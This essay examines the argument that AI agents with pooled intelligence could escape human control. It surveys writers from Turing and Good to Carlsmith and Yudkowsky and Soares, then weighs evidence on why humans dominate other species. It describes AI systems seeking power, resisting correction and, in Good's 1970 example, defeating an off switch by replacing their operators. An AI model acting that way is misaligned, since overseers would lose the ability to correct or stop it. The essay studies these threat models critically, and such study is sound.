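# Why AI agents with greater collective intelligence than humans could be beyond human control

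## The argument in outline

Many people who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control start by comparing species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on human choices about land, hunting and conservation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans owe their position to cleverer brains, so if machines surpassed those brains, humanity's fate would depend on the machines much as the gorillas' fate depends on people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines.

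As it stands this is only an analogy. To test it, one has to spell out the steps, and there are five of them.

1. Humans dominate other species because people have general intelligence and can pool it across many individuals and generations.
2. Machines could pool general intelligence better than people do.
3. Some of these machines will be agents with aims that people did not choose.
4. Such agents could win contests with people for power.
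5. Controlling a system takes abilities that its overseers lose as the gap in capability between them and the system grows.

Conclusion: people could lose control of AI systems, and with it control of their own future.

According to premises 1 and 2, pooled intelligence made humans dominant and machines can have more of it, so machines could become dominant instead. Premise 3 gives people a reason to worry about this, since a very able machine that aims only at what its owners want is a good tool. Premises 4 and 5 describe two ways of losing control. Machines could outmanoeuvre people, or people could lose control without any contest because they can no longer tell whether the machines' work is sound. Showing that machines would lose every open contest would therefore not answer the worry about supervision.

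### What the terms mean

General intelligence, as used in premises 1 and 2, is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. Bostrom describes it similarly, as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan. Pooling is a separate ability, since a brilliant person who could not speak, write or teach would be unable to pass on any discoveries.

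Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. Premises 4 and 5 are easiest to believe if the AI is superintelligent, though neither strictly requires it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a lower threshold, which a system meets if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

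Premise 3 depends on two terms. An agent is a system that pursues goals over time by choosing actions and adjusting its plans when obstacles arise. Alignment is a match between what an AI system aims at and what the people responsible for it want. "Aims that people did not choose" covers goals that engineers specified badly as well as goals that a machine develops on its own. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thinks a badly specified goal is enough for catastrophe when the machine is highly competent and people cannot state their preferences completely and correctly.

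Premise 4 is about power, meaning whatever helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals, such as money, allies, technology and legal authority. The choice of definition matters more here than anywhere else in the argument. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Together, these definitions make it nearly true by definition that more intelligent machines have more power. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, accuses a recent book on AI risk of building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence in a similar way. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" only for abilities like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and excludes "achieving objectives" from its meaning, so whether intelligence brings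 power remains a question of fact.

Control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Control over an AI system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. Premise 5 uses this term along with two others. An overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI that judges and corrects a system's work, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system. A system can be aligned but not under control, such as a benevolent machine that nobody can stop, or the reverse, such as a hostile machine with a working off switch.

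### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, begins with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and proposed destroying every machine. Alan Turing gave the first well-known version from inside computing in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). Speaking on a BBC radio discussion programme, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage.

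Turing allowed for machines that learn and improve. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how such improvement could build on itself. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

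Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good valued one at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that the value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant. By 1970 Good was more uneasy about the proviso. Muehlhauser quotes a passage from that year which says that an off switch might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

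The version of this argument that most people in the field now know is Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If AI systems become better at those tasks and do not want to obey humans, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument has four premises: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, this AI will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the agents will gain control of humanity's future. Coordination is part of Ngo's explanation of human success but is not a separate premise. When asked to rank the premises, each conditional on those before it, Ngo was most confident that people will build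 such AI and least confident that it will consist of agents with large-scale goals.

Carlsmith's report of the following year is longer and more careful about how events would have to unfold. It has six premises about what happens by 2070: capable, planning, strategically aware systems become feasible; there are strong incentives to build them; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive anyway; some of the unsafe ones, once deployed, seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage; the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and this amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Much of the detail concerns what people do, since someone has to release the dangerous systems and nobody can then manage to correct the mistake.

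Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) returned to a blunter argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for two decades. In their view, a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as a modern chess program beats the best human players. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they also think an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would be enough to defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost immediately and set every copy to work on the same goal, whereas people need about twenty years to raise an adult. Of all these authors, they come closest to premise 2, that machines could pool intelligence better than people can.

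### How far the species comparison goes

Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Katja Grace and two co-authors make the same point about elephants and moths in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Greater intelligence is evidently not enough for dominance. Human dominance is also uneven, since people have driven many species extinct but have not managed to get rid of rats.

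Another objection is that a single human, untaught and without help, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so individual intelligence is hard to accept as the explanation for human dominance. Carlsmith notes that the human actors who matter have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, and Grace and her co-authors suggest that the real cause may be the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts. These objections seriously weaken a simple version of the argument, in which the most intelligent animal dominates. They weaken premise 1 much less, because it already includes the intelligence that people pool. But they do mean one has to show that AI systems can share and build on each other's results, as well as that they are very intelligent. Carlsmith sees no obstacle to this, since non-human agents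 can also form groups and use technology, and a company with no humans in it would be free of the human limits and human values that constrain ordinary companies.

Carlsmith thinks the more important disanalogy is that people design AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People choose how to train AI systems, what to connect them to and whether to release them. Bostrom similarly says that humans get to make the first move. This bears mainly on premise 3, and it seems to be the best reason for doubting that humanity is in the gorillas' position. How reassuring it is depends on how well people can steer AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they steer them poorly. They argue that training an AI by rewarding its behaviour could miss its target as oddly as evolution did when it favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. The result was people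 with a sweet tooth, who later invented a sweetener with no calories.

Carlsmith still used the comparison in a 2024 essay, reducing it to the claims that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species and that this is scary. Carlsmith repeated that the logic was very far from airtight and kept the comparison as an intuition pump. That seems about right, since the gorilla comparison gives people a reason to look into the matter, but the five premises need other evidence.

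### Could, probably would, certainly would

Writers who accept the argument draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The weakest is that people could lose control. The five premises alone support only this conclusion, because two of them concern only what machines could do. The claim that people probably would lose control also requires that dangerous agents will be common, that people will deploy them anyway, and that attempts at correction will mostly fail. The claim that people certainly would lose control requires that no safeguard they might realistically adopt can be good enough.

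Ngo and Carlsmith make the weakest claim, but it is still alarming. Ngo sees a "significant chance" that AI will escape human control unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Both figures allow for the possibility that the relevant systems will not be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith thought there was a 65 per cent chance that they would be, so his 2021 estimate is equivalent to about 8 per cent if they are feasible.

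Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds the middle position. His *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares agrees with the sentence in their title, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". The position of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, is less clear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) quotes Hinton as calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, but as saying in April 2024 that the existential risk was really above 50 per cent.

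Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest version and mean it literally. But their certainty depends on someone building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and the last part of their book is about how to prevent that. Russell's view is also conditional. He considers a takeover "almost inevitable" under what he calls the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, but he thinks machines that remain uncertain about what people want might be controllable. So much of the gap between 8 per cent and near-certainty comes from different assumptions about how people will build AI. Some also comes from estimating different outcomes, since everyone dying is much worse than losing control.

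### Where people part ways

Many experts reject the argument, and it would be useful to know which step they reject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. The models split each opinion into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, the study paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones. Excluding pairs from the same speaker left 9,182, and in 82 per cent of these the two conclusions flatly contradicted each other. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were settled.

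Claims about causes made up 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts 25.7 per cent. Disputes over present facts made up 19.0 per cent, about half the share expected from how often the speakers cited facts, and disputes over values 11.1 per cent. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and some of the forecasts in the collection are eight years old. Still, the result is evidence against the common idea that optimists and pessimists disagree simply because they care about different things.

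According to Koçak and colleagues, optimists and pessimists differ mainly over whether they see AI as designed or emergent. Optimists tend to think AI's makers can anticipate what it will do, and some argue that a designed system lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, which in effect denies premise 3. Pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. They most often describe a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. They also often describe technology advancing faster than humans can oversee it, which is close to premise 5.

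The worked example compares the views of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent optimist, with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do at present. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and expects well-behaved AI systems to hold the bad ones in check, much as spam filters deal with spam. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and doubts that the history of countermeasures is any guide to a failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

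## Why humans came to dominate other species

Premise 1 depends on two claims, that humans dominate other species and that they do so because they have general intelligence and can pool it. There are good figures on the dominance, but its cause is harder to establish because such dominance has arisen only once. Researchers have studied the cause by comparing people with apes and large human groups with small ones. Animals that are social but not flexible thinkers, or flexible thinkers but not social, are also useful comparisons.

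### How far human dominance extends

Human dominance is the degree to which the fate of other species depends more on human choices than on their own. Nobody can measure this directly, so the usual stand-in is biomass, the total weight of a group's living members. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36 per cent of mammal biomass, their livestock and pets 59 per cent, and all wild mammals on land and in the sea 5 per cent. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The figures for wild mammals are the least certain, because researchers had population estimates for only about 6 per cent of land species and used a statistical model for the others. A correction of a few percentage points would still leave the wild share below 10 per cent.

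Most of the change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The total for humans and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute. Milo (2025) found that human movement of biomass is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined, and that human walking alone is about six times theirs. Marine animals still move more biomass than any other group, though fishing and whaling have halved the amount since 1850.

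Weight is a crude measure of dominance, since cattle slightly outweigh humans but don't dominate the planet. The figures are still useful because nearly all of the 95 per cent is either human or managed by humans, who decide how many cattle are born, what they eat and when they die.

Human dominance is much weaker over small species that breed fast, so premise 1 is true of gorillas, whales and wolves but at best half true of mosquitoes. Mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Rats are another familiar example, although people have cleared them from some islands, including South Georgia in the South Atlantic. From the 1950s to the 1970s the United States sprayed huge areas of the South with insecticide to get rid of an imported fire ant, but the ant kept spreading. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Human behaviour affects all these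 species enormously, since rats eat human rubbish and fire ants crossed the sea in human ships. But these effects go against human wishes, so they don't count as dominance, which is defined in terms of choices.

### Brainpower, culture or cooperation

The simplest explanation for human dominance is individual intelligence. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which on this view lets a single human outwit other animals.

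A rival explanation is accumulated culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people depend on know-how that no individual could work out alone, and that much of it came from lucky mistakes and occasional experiments that others copied. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of the hunters of Tierra del Fuego, whose bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood to make. A young hunter could learn to make the arrow from someone who already knew how, without needing to be clever enough to invent it.

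The historian Yuval Noah Harari prefers a third explanation, that humans cooperate flexibly in large numbers. In *Sapiens* (2014), he points out that ants and bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, while wolves and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with a few others they know well. Humans can work with millions of strangers because they believe in the same money, laws, gods and nations. In his view, humans and chimpanzees are fairly evenly matched one against one or ten against ten, and humans have the advantage only in groups of more than about 150.

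A thought experiment in Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) helps to separate brainpower from the other two. It compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence produced nearly everything Bob can use, but it was almost entirely the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace concludes that an individual human-level intelligence gets its owner almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

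The timing of human dominance supports Grace. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and human brains have not grown noticeably in that time. Yet for most of that period, people were rare and had only a modest effect on other animals. Our World in Data estimates that 100,000 years ago land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total, and nearly all of them were wild. By 10,000 years ago the total had fallen to 90 million, probably in large part because people had hunted big animals as they spread across the world. The great increase in human and livestock biomass came after farming began, and most of the increase came after 1850, with synthetic fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops. That is much too recent for a change in the human brain to have caused it.

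But Alice and Bob differ in cooperation as well as culture. Alice's best chance to coordinate with others is an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messaging. So we can't use the comparison to tell whether Henrich or Harari is closer to the truth. Grace says this doesn't matter, and for premise 1 that seems right, because culture and cooperation support each other. People have to learn about money and law from earlier generations, and many inventions come from large projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, worked on it, but as Grace remarks, his involvement did not make the job quick.

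A more serious limit of comparing Alice and Bob is that both are human. The comparison can show why some humans have more power than others, but premise 1 is about humans and other animals. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua had the same access to American culture as the boy. She learned to use a spoon and respond to many spoken phrases, but she never learned to talk, and nobody would expect her to have developed Bob's abilities as an adult. So individual brainpower does matter, because it allows a creature to learn what others know. Once a species has enough brainpower for that, further differences between individuals seem to matter much less than the knowledge they share.

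The report calls this combination socially scalable intelligence, meaning intelligence whose results can be shared, stored and combined, so that a group can do far more than any one member could alone. Experimenters can test whether humans are unusual in having it.

### Apes, toddlers and a puzzle box

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from reading or school. The tests about the physical world included finding a reward after the experimenter had moved it, telling a larger quantity from a smaller one, and picking the tool that would work. The social tests included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, and solving a problem after watching a person solve it.

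On the physical tests, the toddlers and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the toddlers got about 74 per cent right, the chimpanzees 36 per cent and the orangutans 33 per cent. If humans just had more general intelligence from an early age, the toddlers should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that children have a specialised ability to learn from others, which then lets them acquire other skills.

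The experimenters were human, so the children had to read the intentions of their own species and the apes those of another. This must have lowered the apes' scores somewhat on the social half of the battery. Human brainpower may also become apparent only later in life. An adult would easily beat a chimpanzee on the physical tests too, but adults have had twenty years of teaching, so testing them would hardly settle the matter.

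*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean et al., 2012) describes a puzzle-box experiment that largely avoids this complaint, because the subjects could learn from members of their own species. The researchers gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four a box with three stages. Each stage gave a better reward than the last and required the solution to the one before, so progress had to accumulate.

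After more than 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours, and only two reached the second. The 35 children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children solved the third stage. Children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won, and the children who received more of this help got further. The researchers saw no teaching among the chimpanzees or capuchins, which each mostly used the box to get food for themselves.

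The experiment was small, and three-year-olds in a nursery have already seen plenty of boxes with knobs and sliding doors, but the gap in results is so large that familiarity seems unlikely to explain all of it. At least one chimpanzee was clever enough to solve all three stages of the puzzle, but the solution did not spread to the others. The children did better as much because they were willing to help each other as because they were good at copying, which gives some support to Harari's explanation as well as Henrich's.

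### How many learners a skill needs

If humans dominate other species because they share knowledge, the number of people who share it should matter. Henrich's model of this idea has become the standard starting point for work on the subject.

In a simple model of cultural learning, N people are trying to learn a skill, such as making a fishing net, and each has a skill level z. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Learners usually end up worse than this expert, most often by an amount α, but results vary by an amount that depends on β. When β is large, a few learners will surpass the expert through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the new best person, and so on.

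Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. On that curve the average result is 0.577β higher than the most common one, so the average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. In a group of N people whose skills follow the curve, the best person is on average β ln N better than the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation therefore gains β ln N by copying the best person rather than a typical one, and loses α − 0.577β because the copies are imperfect. The change in average skill is the gain minus the loss:

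Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill holds steady over the generations when the number of learners is e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical copying loss and β is the spread. It improves with more learners and decays with fewer. If the copying loss is seven times the spread, the break-even number is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With 300 learners, the skill declines by about 0.7β in each generation, even though every learner still copies the best person available.

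Harder skills have a higher α/β, and the threshold rises steeply with it, as the following figures from the formula show.

| α/β | Learners needed to break even | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.74β |

A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 keeps improving at the easier skills but starts to lose a harder one that it had been improving. This happens because each generation has fewer chances to produce someone who matches or beats the previous expert, not because anyone has become less intelligent. *Model 9*, part of an online tutorial on cultural evolution, uses fishhooks as an example. If there are only a few skilled makers, the craft can easily die out, whereas in a large population others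 will carry it on if some forget it or fail to teach it.

In the formula, variation in copying helps, so a population of perfect copyists, with α and β both zero, would never improve. Because N appears inside a logarithm, each additional person adds less than the one before. Doubling the number of learners always adds about 0.69β per generation, whether a village grows from 500 to 1,000 or a country from 50 million to 100 million. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* reaches a different result by modeling contact between populations. In its model, separate groups can combine their inventions into new ones, and small changes in N then have disproportionately large effects on how many cultural traits a population has. Groups with different ideas that are in contact may therefore invent more than the same number of people who all know the same things.

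### Tasmania, Oceania and the laboratory

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island, of whom about 800 were potential learners of a given skill, after excluding children, the old and one sex.

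Henrich doubts that the Tasmanians simply had no use for the missing tools, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, fishing nets, several kinds of barbed spear, sewn clothing and proper canoes. Tierra del Fuego had more people than Tasmania, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. Tasmanian stone tools seem to have got slightly better over the same millennia, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while complicated ones decay.

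In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies and found that those with more people tended to have more kinds of tool for getting food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds. The sample is also very small, and Hawaii is an extreme case that strongly influences the result. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and likewise found that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones.

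In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Every player first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could later learn from what others in the group had made. The larger groups lost less of the know-how, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use. But Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no benefit from having more people to learn from when they asked people to build paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or three predecessors.

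Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) strongly criticise Henrich's model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object to its assumption that everybody copies the most skilled person, since children in many small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. The link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people who are losing a skill can practise more, trade with neighbours or accept a smaller catch, whereas Henrich assumes that they will switch to a simpler technique.

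They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which people who still wove baskets, built bark canoes and made shell necklaces could surely still do. They also discuss eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found the predicted effect of population size. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with how risky the environment was. People whose food supply was more likely to fail had more elaborate equipment.

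Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer the point about parents well in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply published later that year. The 2004 paper already covers the case in which learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole formula by p, so everything happens more slowly, but the break-even number of learners stays the same unless p is zero. The reply also cites studies of the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who first learn from their parents and later from great hunters and respected shamans.

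Their answer on the toolkit studies is only partly convincing. They say that most of the negative studies used census figures, but the theory is about how many people exchange information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. That is a fair criticism, and the 2004 paper already allowed for it, since N, the number of people learning from one another, can be much larger than the local group. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can always say that a small population with many tools must have been well connected. They did not address Tasmania in that reply, leaving it for a separate paper and saying that little in the theory depended on it.

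The dispute continues. *Expanding the causal menu*, a later article on explanations of human evolution, reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. Overall, there is decent laboratory evidence that larger groups can retain more know-how, some evidence from farming societies, and little from hunter-gatherers.

Premise 1 depends little on whether population size explains why one society had more complex tools than another. Vaesen and colleagues deny that it does, but they do not deny that people learn nearly all their technology from others. One alternative explanation they discuss is specialisation, in which a few people become blacksmiths or carpenters so that nobody has to master everything. That is itself a way of pooling intelligence. Environmental risk may explain why some foragers made elaborate traps, but they still had to learn how from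 somebody. The critics do undermine any simple rule that more minds mean more ability, and even among people, large groups spend a lot of effort on coordination. Anyone who wants to apply such a rule to machines will need other evidence.

### Ants, octopuses and Neanderthals

If dominating other species requires both general intelligence and pooling, species with only one of the two should not have become dominant. Ants pool but lack general intelligence. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, which together outweigh all wild birds and mammals. A colony can divide work among millions of members and find a short route to food that no single ant has surveyed. Leafcutter ants farm a fungus on chewed leaves.

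Ants are good evidence that cooperation on a huge scale is not enough by itself to dominate other species. They have done extremely well by weight and numbers, and people have had little success in controlling some of them, but no ant colony decides whether gorillas survive. An ant species has to evolve to change its way of life much. Leafcutter ants, for example, have little choice about what they farm. Their ancestors started growing fungus more than 50 million years ago, and they still grow it. By contrast, humans went from the first fields to fertiliser factories in roughly 10,000 years with more or less the same genes.

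Octopuses have the opposite combination. They can open jars, find their way through mazes and carry coconut shells to hide in. But most species live alone and die within a year or two, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she cannot pass on what she has learned and each young octopus starts from nothing. This is roughly what premise 1 would lead us to expect of a flexible animal that cannot pool its discoveries. It is weak evidence, however, because octopuses also live under water, where fire and metalworking are impossible, so they might not have developed much technology even if they had lived long lives in groups.

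The disappearance of the Neanderthals is harder for premise 1 to explain. Their brains were about as large as modern humans'. They controlled fire, hunted large animals together and glued stone points to wooden shafts with birch tar, so they had both general intelligence and culture to some degree. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe. A supporter of premise 1 might say that modern humans pooled their knowledge better, since Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups. Genetic evidence suggests that there were few Neanderthals.

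Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any such advantage. Their paper, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, starts from a Europe with room for a limited number of bands, all of them Neanderthal. Occasionally a band dies out, and another band chosen at random splits to fill the gap. The two species are equally capable, but new bands of modern humans sometimes arrive from Africa, while no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere. Modern humans can therefore return if they die out by chance, but Neanderthals cannot. Given enough time, modern humans always take over the whole continent, and Kolodny and Feldman find that this can happen within the period the archaeological record allows.

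A model like this shows what chance and migration could have done, but not whether modern humans also had an advantage. Neanderthals would probably have disappeared even if the two species had been equal, so their disappearance does not show that a more intelligent or better connected species beat them. It is also the closest thing there is to a contest between two species that could both think and share what they knew. Because its cause is so uncertain, the case for premise 1 has to rest on the comparison with apes and on the recent growth in human power.

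### Is general intelligence good for survival?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, August 2026) questions whether humans have been such a success. Klotz argues that people tend to measure success by what they happen to be good at, such as technology. A more neutral measure would be how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Plants and bacteria also vastly exceed all animals in total weight.

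Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the animals that came through it tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Nothing indicates that brains helped, and mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. Among living mammals, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have long pregnancies and few young. (Birds with relatively large brains do have lower death rates, so a trait can be good for individuals and bad for their species.)

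General intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it, which Klotz calls the existential risk paradox. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, because the knowledge that lets a species reshape its surroundings also lets it wreck them.

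This does not work as an objection to premise 1, because lasting a long time is different from dominating other species. Horseshoe crabs have been around for 450 million years, but drug companies use their blood to test injectable medicines for contamination, fishermen use them as bait, and their prospects depend a good deal on what American regulators decide. Nuclear weapons are evidence that humans have a great deal of power, but also that they may not keep it for long.

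The evidence on survival is also weaker than it appears. Klotz compares humans, a single species, with whole groups such as sharks and crocodilians, whose individual species have come and gone. Groups that old should be compared with mammals or vertebrates, of which humans are one recent member. No species with general intelligence has yet faced a mass extinction like those in the fossil record, so we cannot infer from those events how one would fare. Klotz acknowledges this, and adds that the surviving ancient lineages are a biased sample and that culture might enable people to manage the risks they create.

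General intelligence may still be dangerous to its owners, however good their intentions. Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned machine with general intelligence would have this problem. That is a guess, because humans are the only example and are not yet extinct. But it is a reason to be careful about calling human dominance a "success". Premise 1 requires only that pooled intelligence has given humans power over other species, not that humans are wise enough to survive having it.

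## How machines could pool intelligence better than people

People pool intelligence by talking, writing and teaching, but they lose a lot in the process. Machines can also exchange messages and documents, and a developer can make complete copies of a trained machine, run it faster, or retrain it and replace every copy. Premise 2 is that these extra abilities could make machines better than people at pooling intelligence, even if no single machine is cleverer than a person.

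Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Premise 2 is mainly about the collective form, although speed would make a collective more effective. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two.

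Ngo describes three routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The first is copying. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer who can afford to train one can usually afford to run many copies. The second is cultural learning, in which AI systems learn from each other as people do. The third is recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

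### Copies, speed and shared memory

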